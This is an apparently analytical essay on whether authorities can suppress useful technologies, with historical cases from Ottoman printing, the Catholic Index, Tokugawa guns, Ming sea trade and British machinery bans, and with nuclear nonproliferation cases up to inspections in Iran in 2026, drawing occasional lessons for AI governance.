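Three cases are too few to prove a pattern, and the revulsion people feel toward each technology varies along with its rewards. Cloning disgusts many people, while geoengineering is more likely to frighten them.

More than a few people could have broken these norms. Thousands of fertility clinics have some of the skills needed to implant an edited embryo, but few people have been both able and willing. Suppose 20,000 people have the necessary skills. If one in 20,000 is willing, we should expect one attempt. If a profitable market makes one in 200 willing, we should expect 100. A professional norm works almost entirely by making people less willing, so a large reward directly weakens it. Controls on a scarce input, such as the Broad Institute's licences, would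 still limit what willing people could do.

Governments do sometimes abandon military projects without an international authority. Maas, in Verfassungsblog, lists Project Westford, an American plan to secure radio communications by putting half a billion copper needles into orbit. But communications satellites soon did the job better, so the United States lost little by giving it up. Maas finds that states have held back more easily when development was long and uncertain and produced nothing to sell along the way, when one institution controlled the work, and when the public disliked it. Those conditions are absent or weaker for AI. Korzekwa adds that the taboo on geoengineering took hold while the field was young, whereas many people have already built careers in AI.

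Professional norms are weakest when a government wants the technology for war. The government can keep the project secret from colleagues who would object, and it can offer scientists honour and money for work that would otherwise disgrace them. Some may need little persuading, as when many of the physicists at Los Alamos joined the atomic bomb project because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Once rival governments fear each other in this way, ostracism hardly matters, and restraint depends on whether they can reach an agreement and trust each other to keep it.

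## Can rulers and churches block what their neighbours use? Evidence from 1450 to 1850

Between 1450 and 1850, several governments and one church forbade useful technologies at the risk of falling behind their neighbours. Some of the controls lasted for centuries, even though printers, smugglers and craftsmen could often take their business elsewhere. The survival of these controls seems to contradict the sceptics' claim that competition between states forces rulers to give up every such ban, but a law can remain in force long after most people have stopped obeying it.

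### Printing in the Ottoman Empire

Johannes Gutenberg was printing books in Germany by the 1450s. In 1493 David and Samuel ibn Nahmias, Jewish refugees from Spain, opened a press in Istanbul, the Ottoman capital. The city's Jewish printers eventually produced about 800 works in Hebrew characters, according to Titleman's *Mobility, Change, and A Shared History*. Armenians opened a press there in the 1560s. But Istanbul had no press for books in Turkish, which Muslims wrote in Arabic script, until Sultan Ahmed III authorised one in 1727. So for more than 230 years Muslims did without a technology that their neighbours in the same city were using.

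The sultans quickly adopted other foreign inventions. They encountered firearms in the 1380s, and by the mid-sixteenth century most of the Janissaries, their standing infantry, carried them. Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, attribute the difference to each invention's effect on the taxes a sultan could collect.

In their account, people pay taxes more willingly when they believe a ruler has the right to rule, and religious scholars were good at persuading them. The scholars preached the Friday sermon in the sultan's name and taught mostly by word of mouth. One chief jurist ruled that a tithe, literally a tenth of the harvest, could lawfully be as high as half. Cheap books would have let people learn without the scholars, making the scholars' support less valuable to the sultan.

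Suppose a country produces a surplus S₀. The ruler taxes it at a rate t but loses a fraction δ of the tax to evasion, corruption and the cost of collection, and so keeps a share β₀ = t(1 − δ). Religious backing makes δ smaller. A new technology multiplies the surplus by θ, where θ = 1 means that nobody uses it and θ* is its most productive use. It also changes the share that the ruler can collect, by an amount that depends on γ, which is negative if the technology weakens the ruler's backing. Revenue is then

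R(θ) = β₀S₀ × θe^(γθ)

and it rises with θ only while 1 + γθ is positive. If γ is above −1/θ*, the ruler gains from every use of the technology and allows it freely. If γ is below −1, the ruler loses from any use at all and bans it. In between, the ruler does best by allowing the technology up to θ = −1/γ and forbidding the rest.

The table shows this calculation for a hypothetical technology that would double the surplus (θ* = 2). All changes are relative to a complete ban.

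| γ | Ruler's share under free use | Ruler's revenue under free use | Ruler's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | Falls 26% | Rises 48% | Allow it freely |
| −0.7 | Falls 50% | Falls 1% | Allow some uses, and gain 6% |
| −1.2 | Falls 70% | Falls 40% | Ban it |

With a γ of −1.2, the country would be twice as rich, but its ruler would be 40% poorer. Firearms had the opposite effect, because they helped rulers conquer land and made soldiers better at collecting taxes.

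A ruler also has to subtract the cost of enforcement from the gains of a ban. A ban on Arabic type was fairly cheap to enforce, since an inspector could recognise the letters without reading the book. Enforcement cost more in Europe, where a printer in trouble could move to the next state. European kings also depended less on the Church for their authority by then, so they had less to lose from printing.

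In a companion paper, *Political Legitimacy and Technology Adoption* (2011), Coşgel and colleagues add the danger of foreign attack. Better technology makes a ruler more likely to survive an attack, so a threatened ruler has more reason to accept it, but may still refuse if he would lose too much domestic support. They apply this to Tsarist Russia, where many nobles held key posts in the bureaucracy and lived off serf farming. Russia lost the Crimean War in 1856 but didn't fully accept industrialisation until the last two decades of the century, about a generation later.

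On this theory, the sultan could allow Turkish printing in 1727 because religious scholars had become less useful to him. A few families had taken over the highest religious posts, corruption had damaged the scholars' reputation, and provincial notables had become an alternative source of support. This is plausible, but nobody can directly measure how useful the scholars were (γ). A theory that can explain both the ban and its end by a change in something unmeasured needs strong independent evidence that there was a ban.

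### Whether the sultans banned printing

Nobody has ever produced the edicts by which Sultan Bayezid II is usually said to have banned printing in 1485 and his son to have renewed the ban in 1515, on pain of death. As Coşgel and colleagues acknowledge, a writer who mentioned one in 1911 was soon challenged on the grounds that Ottoman archives hold no edicts from before 1553.

The historian Kathryn Schwartz thinks the Ottoman ban on printing is a rumour. Her paper *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017) traces the rumour from early modern Europe to nineteenth-century Ottomans, who adopted it, and then to twentieth-century historians. According to her abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023) reprints, European scholars assumed that printing was a normal part of progress and wanted to know what was wrong with a society that did without it.

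Coşgel and colleagues reply that some severe restriction must have existed, with or without an edict. The permission of 1727 contains a promise that printing would be "unveiled like a bride and will not again be hidden", which suggests that someone had been restricting it. They add that before the eighteenth century, the only printed books Ottoman readers had in Arabic script came from abroad.

The sultan's permission in 1727 is decent evidence that a printer needed his approval by then. The lack of earlier printed books is much weaker evidence of a restriction, because low demand would have had the same effect. Titleman lists several possible reasons for low demand: readers admired fine manuscripts, cheaper manuscripts could compete with print, and Arabic letters were hard to cast and set. The French scholar Antoine Galland reported little market for printed books. Christians in Aleppo were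 also printing in Arabic script by 1706, which is hard to reconcile with a strict ban on printing in that script.

Sales after 1727 don't settle the matter, because the sultan barred the new press from printing religious books, probably the most popular kind, and the exclusion lasted until 1802. İbrahim Müteferrika, who ran the press, published only 17 books, and the whole industry produced 33 by the end of the century. Ayalon, in *The Arabic Print Revolution*, dates the real start of printing in Turkish and Arabic to the nineteenth century.

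It is also unclear whether the scholars opposed printing. Başaran's *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (2023) finds that from 1727 the authorities appointed religious scholars to check the books for accuracy, and that senior judges helped to revive the press after Müteferrika died. Scholars who opposed printing in 1500 could have changed their minds by 1727, especially once they had control of it. But blaming them for the delay requires evidence from the earlier period, and there is very little.

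Ottoman printing is a poor example of successful suppression, because nobody knows whether people would otherwise have printed thousands of books or almost none. From 1727 the sultans regulated the press by licensing it, excluding some subjects and having scholars check the rest.

### The Catholic Index of Prohibited Books

The Catholic Church was one of the first users of the printing press and never tried to suppress it, only particular books. Pope Paul IV issued the first Roman *Index of Prohibited Books* in 1559, condemning about 1,000 writings. More than half contained nothing against religion and were listed only because their authors had left the faith.

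The Inquisition enforced the Index of forbidden books, and could excommunicate people who kept them and confiscate their property. In 1571 the Church added a department, the Congregation of the Index. Rome considered its list binding on all Catholics, but in practice it needed local rulers' help to enforce it. Bavaria and Portugal adopted the revised list of 1564, France and most of Germany did not, and Spain kept its own. Venice hardly censored its printers until 1547, when a shift in the European balance of power changed its relationship with the papacy, according to Comino, Galasso and Graziano in *Censorship, industry structure, and creativity*.

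Book bans are a rare case in which we can reasonably estimate what would have happened without the ban. *Freedom of the Press?* (Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert, 2021) matched the indexes of forbidden authors with a catalogue of about 710,000 editions, then compared listed authors with unlisted ones in the same cities, before and after each index appeared. In the three decades before the University of Paris issued its index in 1544, a given listed author had a 2.3% chance of being printed in a given city within 500 km of Paris in a given decade. The index reduced that chance by 1.5 percentage points, or about two-thirds.

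This comparison may slightly exaggerate the effect, because a printer who dropped a forbidden author might have published a permitted one instead, widening the gap between the two groups. But listed and unlisted authors had followed similar trends before the Paris index, which is a good sign that the comparison is fair.

The indexes worked best near the authorities that issued them. The Venetian index of 1549 cut the chance by 3 percentage points in Venetian territory and 1.2 points elsewhere. The Munich index of 1582 cut it by 1.2 points in Bavaria and had no clear effect elsewhere. The indexes of Paris, Louvain and Venice also had more effect in cities surrounded by places named after saints, which Becker and colleagues use as a rough sign of piety. If they are right, some printers obeyed because they thought the Church was entitled to forbid the books, which left the authorities with less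 to enforce.

Forbidden books moved to places where censors were weak. Printers in Lyon took business from those in Paris, and presses in Holland also gained. Oxford librarians used the Index as a guide to the best Protestant scholarship, according to The New York Review of Books. The later indexes did not measurably affect the printing of Protestant authors, but the Roman and Parma lists did reduce the printing of other forbidden writers.

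The Church also had to make exceptions for useful books. Italian doctors couldn't easily do without medical works by Protestant physicians. The Church couldn't simply ban these works, so it issued reading licences and removed the offending passages, according to Times Higher Education's *Forbidden Knowledge, by Hannah Marcus*. The censors needed doctors' help deciding what to cut, and so came to depend on the profession they were trying to control.

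Catholic censorship may have severely damaged Italian scholarship. In *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, Blasutto and de la Croix (2023) studied nearly 3,000 published scholars at Italian universities and academies. The median scholar active between 1470 and 1539 had 93 publications, counting later editions. The median fell to 27 for those active between 1680 and 1749, while in Great Britain and Ireland it rose from 77 to 137.

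To estimate how much of the decline was due to censorship, Blasutto and de la Croix built a model in which printers choose between conformist and non-conformist books, and each generation of authors learns from the previous generation's books. Censorship therefore removes some books and leaves later authors fewer good non-conformist ideas to build on, so talented people move into safer subjects. One of their examples is Michelangelo Ricci, a capable Roman mathematician who gave up mathematics for church law.

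In the model, censoring 18% of non-conformist books was enough to reduce the share of non-conformist authors from 52% to 29%. Without censorship, the average logarithm of publications per scholar would have been 43% higher. The difference in actual publications would be much larger. For example, a 43% rise in the logarithm would take a scholar from 27 publications to about 110. Half of the loss from censorship came from people switching to safer work. Italy's falling income had about a quarter as much effect as censorship.

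These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, and Italy also suffered from war, plague and the shift of trade to the Atlantic. But in the model, an authority can do a lot of damage even if it blocks fewer than one forbidden book in five, because the risk deters people from writing more of them.

Some thinkers left instead. *The unintended consequences of censorship* (Becker, Pino and Vidal Robert, 2022) finds that German cities that kept printing forbidden authors attracted more famous people. Those cities may already have been livelier, so their defiance wasn't necessarily what attracted people.

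The Index lasted just over 400 years. Its final edition came out in 1948, and the Vatican removed its legal force in June 1966, by which time people had been reading Copernicus freely for well over a century. The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith's *Notification regarding the abolition of the Index of books* (1966) still called it morally binding, as a warning to Catholics against dangerous writings. NZPA-Reuter's *Banned Books* reported that the Church had decided to rely on the consciences of its members and the vigilance of its bishops.

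### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, during a long period of civil war, and Japanese smiths were soon making their own. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American essayist Noel Perrin argues that late sixteenth-century Japan probably had more guns than any other country, and that it then deliberately went back to the sword.

In Perrin's account, the Tokugawa shoguns, who took power after the wars, gradually shrank the gun industry. From 1607 they concentrated gunmaking in the town of Nagahama, where smiths needed permission from a government commissioner to fill an order. The government then approved fewer orders. By 1706 its regular purchases had fallen to 35 large guns one year and 250 small ones the next. Perrin thinks this was possible because the islands were hard to invade and because the samurai, a large warrior class, disliked a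 weapon that let a farmer kill a swordsman.

Historians of Japan have objected that the country never gave up guns. David Howell's *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) describes villages with many guns, which farmers used to scare off or kill the boar and deer that ate their crops. In some domains, villagers had more guns than the samurai. The shogunate surveyed and registered these guns in the late seventeenth century, but it let farmers keep many of them. Peasants who rose in protest usually left their guns at home.

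On this evidence, the shoguns regulated firearms rather than suppressing them. They also had little need for new ones, because Japan had no major war for more than two centuries after they crushed the Shimabara rebellion in 1638, in which both sides used guns. Armies at peace buy few weapons even without restrictions, so we can't tell from Perrin's production figures how much of the decline was due to the controls and how much to the peace.

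Foreign competition did end the arrangement, starting before American warships arrived in 1853. News that Britain was defeating China in the First Opium War alarmed Japanese officials. In 1841 the gunnery expert Takashima Shūhan demonstrated Western guns and drill near Edo, now Tokyo, and by the early 1850s the domain of Saga was casting iron cannon. Japan had fallen far behind in weapons and had to sign humiliating treaties, but within about 50 years it had an army and navy modern enough to defeat Russia.

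### The Ming ban on private sea trade

The first Ming emperor forbade private overseas trade in 1371. Foreign goods could still enter China legally with official missions that brought tribute to the court. Later rulers also restricted the building of large seagoing ships. Local officials and coastal garrisons had to enforce these rules along thousands of kilometres of shore, where many families made their living from the sea.

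Smuggling was most common when breaking the ban was most profitable. In the sixteenth century Japan had plenty of silver and Japanese buyers wanted Chinese silk, so smugglers could make a fortune by trading one for the other. They gathered on islands such as Shuangyu, near Ningbo, where they traded with Japanese and Portuguese merchants. Powerful local families invested in the voyages. When an official named Zhu Wan destroyed the Shuangyu base in 1548 and executed captured smugglers, these families' allies at court had him dismissed, and he killed himself.

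Smuggling then turned into war. In *Autarky and the Rise and Fall of Piracy in Ming China* (2014), the economists James Kai-sing Kung and Chicheng Ma tested whether the ban caused the piracy. They used records of pirate raids to compare coastal prefectures well suited to producing silk, which had the most to gain from trade, with those that were not. If the ban was the cause, raids should have increased most in the silk areas when enforcement became strict, from about 1550 to 1567, and Kung and Ma estimated that the rise there was about 1.3 times greater. Chinese sources called the raiders Japanese, but many were Chinese merchants and sailors who had lost their legal living.

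Silk areas were also richer, which might have attracted pirates anyway, but wealth alone should have attracted them all the time. Instead, raids surged when the court enforced the ban strictly and subsided after it relaxed the ban in 1567 and licensed private ships to sail from a port in Fujian. The court had also been fighting the pirates hard, so legal trade may not be the only reason the raids subsided.

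The Ming ban was a real attempt at suppression. It stayed in force for nearly two centuries because officials often ignored the smuggling, and it became unsustainable when they tried to enforce it. Nobody knows how much the ban held back Chinese seafaring, because the court also stopped its own great voyages to the Indian Ocean in the 1430s, for separate reasons.

### Britain's artisans and machines

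Britain used its new technology freely but tried to stop foreigners from getting it. A law of 1718 punished anyone who recruited skilled workers for foreign employers. Artisans who ignored an official warning to come home could lose their property and their rights as British subjects. From 1750 Parliament also banned the export of a growing range of textile machinery, and later of plans and models. Customs officers searched cargoes, and manufacturers reported recruiters who approached their workers.

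Technology spread abroad mainly through people. In *Damming the Flood* (1977) and later work, the historian David Jeremy shows that officials struggled to enforce the laws, and that skilled emigrants did more than smuggled machines to establish the new textile industry in America. An exporter could take a machine apart and send the pieces separately, but somebody at the other end still had to know how to make it work. An artisan who had that knowledge could board a ship by claiming to be a farmer.

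Samuel Slater emigrated to the United States in 1789, after an apprenticeship in an English cotton mill. Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant, had already bought spinning machines based on English designs, but nobody could get them to run properly. Slater had a working version by the end of 1790, about 20 years after Richard Arkwright built his first water-powered mill in England. Another English mechanic, William Cockerill, was building spinning machines in what is now Belgium by 1799.

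Twenty years is a useful lead in a new industry, but the bans explain at most part of it. America had few experienced mechanics, labour there was expensive, and the two countries were at war for part of that time. The bans may have added a few years to the lead.

Britain's restrictions on the emigration of artisans and the export of machinery ended when British industry stopped agreeing about them. Textile manufacturers wanted to keep machinery from their foreign competitors, but the firms that built it wanted to sell it abroad. Parliament let artisans emigrate freely from 1824, began to license more exports of machinery soon afterwards, and abolished the remaining restrictions in 1843. By then the Belgians were making and exporting their own machines.

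### Why some controls outlasted competition

The cases differ in how much pressure came from outside and how much help the authorities had at home.

| Case | Suppression or regulation | Rivals | Borders | Allies at home | Lasting damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ottoman printing | Disputed before 1727, then regulation | Strong, but printing won few battles | Imported books got in | Perhaps religious scholars | Possibly large, but hard to separate from low demand |
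| Catholic Index | Suppression of particular books | Protestant printers | Easy to cross | Inquisitors and some rulers | Probably large in Italy |
| Tokugawa guns | Regulation | Few until the 1840s | Sea, with little foreign shipping | Samurai | Outdated weapons, but a quick recovery |
| Ming sea trade | Suppression, with exceptions | Foreign merchants more than armies | A long coast | Some officials, but few coastal families | Raids, and perhaps weaker seafaring |
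| British machinery | Attempted suppression abroad only | Foreign manufacturers | Busy ports | Textile manufacturers | Little in Britain |

The Ottomans faced dangerous rivals throughout this period, yet they adopted guns quickly and Turkish printing very slowly. An army without guns could lose a war the next year, whereas the harm from lacking printing presses might take generations to appear. This fits the sceptics' narrower prediction that bans fail soonest when a technology's advantage is large and quick. The broader claim that outside competition eventually defeats every ban is too strong unless it allows for delays of several centuries.

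These cases probably understate what a worldwide authority could do, because nobody could escape it the way a printer could leave Paris for Lyon or an English mechanic could sail to Rhode Island. But the Ming court governed the whole Chinese coast and still failed, because the people it relied on for enforcement could make money from smuggling.

Domestic support seems to matter at least as much as border control. Britain was an island with a capable customs service, yet its ban on exporting machinery became hard to defend once machine makers were powerful enough to oppose it. The samurai had good reasons to support controls on guns, and pious printers may have obeyed the Index without much supervision.

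The longest-lasting controls weren't always the strictest. The Index lasted longest partly because it left most printing alone, and the shoguns could control guns for so long partly because they let farmers use them. Both allowed the most valuable uses, so fewer people had a strong reason to cheat. An authority that feared even a single use of a technology could not allow such exceptions.

### The bias in famous cases

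Five famous examples are a poor sample of all the bans that rulers attempted. Historians rarely write books about bans that failed within a few years. Few people have heard, for instance, that the scribes of Paris delayed the printing press there for about 20 years. If 95 of 100 attempted bans collapsed within a decade and historians wrote mainly about the other five, readers would conclude that bans usually last for centuries.

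Complete successes in suppressing a technology are easy to miss, such as the weapons plans that states quietly abandoned. The famous bans tend to be on technologies that flourished elsewhere, which makes the bans look foolish in retrospect.

People who tell these stories also have their own purposes. Early modern Europeans used the supposed Ottoman ban to explain why they were ahead. Perrin, writing during the Cold War, wanted to show that people could give up nuclear weapons. In both cases, specialists later found that the evidence for a ban was weaker than the story suggested. A better study would list the technologies that reached a region, record every attempt to restrict them, including forgotten ones, and follow each attempt to its end.

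## Can rival states forgo a powerful technology? The record on nuclear weapons

Only a few dozen states could ever have built nuclear weapons, and historians have traced nearly every one that tried, so the record includes even the forgotten attempts. Nuclear weapons are also a hard test of restraint, because nothing else quite replaces them.

Governments have considered two main ways of controlling nuclear weapons. In 1946 the United States proposed an international body that would own the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry. The Soviet Union refused, and since 1970 most states have relied on a treaty that lets five countries keep their bombs for the time being and requires the other members to accept inspections.

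### Why the planners of 1946 distrusted inspection

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State asked a committee led by his deputy, Dean Acheson, how the world might control atomic energy. The committee consulted a panel that included David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. Their plan, published that March, became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

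The consultants thought inspectors would fail to prevent bomb-making if each country ran its own nuclear plants. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge a government's intentions as well as its actions. A government could obey the rules for years and then seize its own stockpile. Rivals would still race to build plants that were legal but useful in a war. The consultants also doubted that first-rate scientists would want to spend their careers policing other people's work.

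They proposed instead that an Atomic Development Authority control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make bomb material. Countries would keep the safer work, such as medical research and running power stations on specially treated fuel. The consultants overestimated how hard it would be to turn that fuel into a bomb, but the rest of the design didn't depend on that estimate.

International ownership would have made cheating much easier to recognise, because any national enrichment plant would have been a violation whatever its purpose. Inspectors would only have had to find the plant, whereas under inspection alone they would also have had to judge whether it was innocent. The authority would also have spread its own plants among many countries, so that no government could gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its soil. Any seizure would have warned other countries while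 they still had time to respond.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet refusal

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to a new UN commission. Baruch combined the report with his own views and announced the result on 14 June 1946, according to Wu's *The Baruch Plan* (1972), a study for Congress. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a rival plan five days later.

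| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous plants | The international authority | The authority, through ownership or management | National governments |
| What happens to violators | Other states get early warning and decide what to do | Certain punishment, with no veto | National courts punish offenders, and the Security Council keeps its veto |
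| When the United States gives up its bombs | At some stage of a gradual transition, left for later decision | After the controls are working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |

Baruch thought that a law without punishment was worthless and that a great power must not be able to veto its own punishment. Acheson objected that a clause barring such vetoes would add nothing except another reason for the Soviet Union to refuse. Punishing a great power for building atomic bombs would mean war, and states willing to go to war wouldn't need the Security Council's permission.

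The order of steps was a harder problem. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to reveal its uranium deposits and open its territory to foreigners while the United States still had bombs and Soviet cities had no defence against them. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building some. Negotiators can often solve this kind of problem by dividing a bargain into small steps, so that neither side risks much at once. That was difficult here because even a handful of bombs mattered so much, and the United States had only about nine in mid-1946. American scientists also couldn't unlearn what they knew, so even a disarmed United States could have rebuilt its arsenal faster than any other country could build one.

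Soviet leaders had other reasons to refuse. They expected America's friends to have a majority in the authority, which would have controlled part of the Soviet economy. Stalin had also ordered an all-out effort to build a Soviet bomb after Hiroshima, and may never have intended to stop. The UN commission endorsed the American approach in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the endorsement was useless without Soviet agreement. Wu recounts that the negotiators admitted in May 1948 that they were at a stalemate. Talks ended in November 1949, less than three months after the first Soviet test.

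Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, judge that the Baruch Plan's failure was "overdetermined", meaning several causes were each enough to produce it. The American and Soviet governments had conflicting interests around the world, expected very different things from an agreement, and had grown more distrustful of each other since early 1945. By mid-1946 the American administration had given up hope. A more tactful negotiator than Baruch would therefore probably have failed too.

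Zaidi and Dafoe also draw a more encouraging lesson from the fact that a proposal that would normally have seemed naive became the official policy of the only country with the bomb. It won support even from people who saw the world mainly in terms of national power, though some of that support was cynical and it didn't last. Zaidi and Dafoe, who were looking for lessons for technologies such as AI, warn that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side. Because nobody ever tried the design, its failure doesn't show that such an authority couldn't work, only that rivals may not agree to one.

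### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, required much less of the powers that already had the bomb. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return they may develop nuclear power, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

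The treaty relies on the kind of inspection that the consultants of 1946 considered too weak. Members may own enrichment plants but must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors count it, seal containers and install cameras. These checks, called safeguards, are meant to detect missing material before anyone could turn it into a bomb. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains an explosion, as roughly enough for one bomb.

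Iraq exposed a serious gap in this system. It had joined the treaty, and inspectors regularly visited the sites it declared. After its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered a large secret weapons programme, partly in buildings next to ones they knew. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets inspectors see more places and information. It is voluntary, so a state that wants to hide something can decline to sign it.

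Supplier controls make up for some of these weaknesses. In 1974 India tested a device containing plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agreed to restrict sales of the most sensitive equipment. The controls create a chokepoint without a central authority, since each government enforces the rules on its own companies. They slowed several programmes, but the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan evaded them by buying parts from many small firms, and later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In 2008 the group made an exception for India under American pressure, though India had never joined the treaty.

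### Far fewer nuclear states than Kennedy feared

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy said he was haunted by the thought that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. By 1975 there were about seven, including India, which had tested only one device, and Israel, which has never admitted having the bomb. Today there are nine. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

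Kennedy's numbers are a poor estimate of what would have happened without controls. He was trying to win support for a treaty banning nuclear tests, and forecasters of the time often assumed that any country able to build a bomb would want one. Counting actual attempts is a better guide. By the political scientist Philipp Bleek's count, about 30 states have at least explored building nuclear weapons, fewer than 20 made a serious attempt, and ten succeeded, including South Africa, which later dismantled its bombs. So roughly two-thirds of the states that showed an interest stopped before they had a weapon.

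| State | How far it got | What seems to have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Weapons research until the 1960s | Cost, opposition at home, and some confidence in American protection |
| South Korea | An early programme in the 1970s | American threats to the alliance |
| Taiwan | Secret work until 1988 | American pressure after a scientist defected |
| Argentina and Brazil | Competing enrichment programmes | Civilian rule, and an agreement to inspect each other |
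| South Africa | Six bombs | Fewer outside threats, and the approaching end of white rule |
| Libya | Centrifuge parts and a bomb design | Sanctions, and a deal with Britain and the United States in 2003 |

The treaty was seldom the main reason for stopping in these cases, though it gave several governments a respectable way to make their decision permanent. Sweden's programme wound down before the treaty took effect. South Korea and Taiwan depended on American protection, and the United States threatened to withdraw it. An alliance can restrain a state both by reducing its need for the bomb and by giving its protector something to take away.

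States that don't want the bomb are more willing to sign the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, so simply comparing members with non-members would be misleading. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), using governments' behaviour towards other treaties to estimate how willing each was to join. They still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The correction depends on those estimates, which may be wrong for a government that secretly wants a bomb but sincerely signs many other treaties.

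Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that the threat of sanctions deters states that depend on the United States for trade or protection from starting nuclear weapons programmes. After Congress passed laws in the late 1970s requiring the government to cut off aid to countries that pursued the bomb, states started new programmes less often. Those that still did were mainly isolated regimes with less to lose. In his view, sanctions seem ineffective because we see mostly the failures, such as Pakistan and North Korea, which kept building despite them.

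Suppose ten states are tempted to build a bomb, and the threat of sanctions deters eight of them. The other two go ahead, face sanctions and finish their bombs. Counting only the sanctions imposed would give a success rate of zero, even though the threat worked in eight cases out of ten. Famous bans have the opposite problem, because their failures are easier to forget. The fall in new programmes could also have other causes, since by the late 1970s many of the states most interested in a bomb had already built one or given up. Miller's argument is more convincing because the states that kept trying were the ones it predicts.

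Sanctions and the treaty also support each other, so their effects cannot be neatly separated. Inspectors find evidence that justifies sanctions, and sanctions are easier to defend when the target has broken a promise it made under the treaty. But the United States applied sanctions selectively. In the 1980s it continued to give Pakistan aid because it needed help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan, and it had tolerated Israel's programme since 1969.

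### Bombing reactors: Iraq in 1981 and 2003

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, shortly before it was due to start operating. Iraq had accepted safeguards on the reactor, and the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Israel's government said the attack had saved the country from an Iraqi nuclear bomb.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used Iraqi sources and interviews with Iraqi scientists to test that claim in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011). Before the attack, Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to build nuclear weapons, but it had no organised weapons programme, and the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for a bomb. After the attack, Saddam Hussein ordered a secret weapons programme, gave it far more people and money, and switched to enriching uranium, which was easier to hide. By 1991, Iraq was close to being able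 to build a weapon. Braut-Hegghammer concludes that the attack probably increased the long-term danger.

We can't know whether Saddam would have ordered the programme anyway, perhaps a few years later and with a working reactor to help. One case doesn't prove that bombing always backfires. Israel destroyed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007 and Syria never rebuilt it, though civil war broke out four years later. The effect of bombing seems to depend on whether the target can restart its work in secret.

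Iraq's nuclear programme ended in 1991, after the country lost the Gulf War, and inspectors then spent years taking apart what remained. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded, arguing that Iraq still had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Less than two weeks earlier, the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, had told the Security Council that inspectors, who had been back for more than three months, had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The inspectors had asked for more time. After the invasion, an American-led search confirmed that the programme had ended in 1991.

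So the inspectors had reached the right conclusion, and the states that claimed to be enforcing the rules ignored it. The war killed well over 100,000 people. It illustrates the critics' fear of selective enforcement, although no central authority ordered it. The Security Council had refused to authorise the invasion, and two of its permanent members went ahead anyway.

### Iran after the attacks of 2025 and 2026

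Under a 2015 deal with the major powers, Iran limited its enrichment and gave inspectors unusually wide access in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran gradually broke the deal's limits. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, mainly for failing to explain nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites.

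Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. By then Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). This stock contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235 (440.9 × 0.6), enough for about ten bombs by the agency's standard if Iran enriched it further. The agency is supposed to verify such material every month.

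Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. By that measure they were much more effective than any inspection, but Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, and the inspectors lost track of the uranium. The agency and Western governments believed that most of it had survived, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. Just before the strikes, Iran had declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that inspectors had to cancel a visit planned for the day the bombing began, and that the IAEA still doesn't know exactly where the plant is.

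Inspectors regained some access and then lost most of it again. The IAEA (2025) told its board that by November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of the sites that the bombing had missed. But that month Iran cancelled an agreement on further inspections, and on 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again. Since then the agency has inspected only the Bushehr power station, in June and September. According to ABC News' *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's sites* (2026), the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said in June that an interim American–Iranian deal would let inspectors visit the enrichment sites. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran* reported that Iran insisted key sites would stay closed until there was a final agreement.

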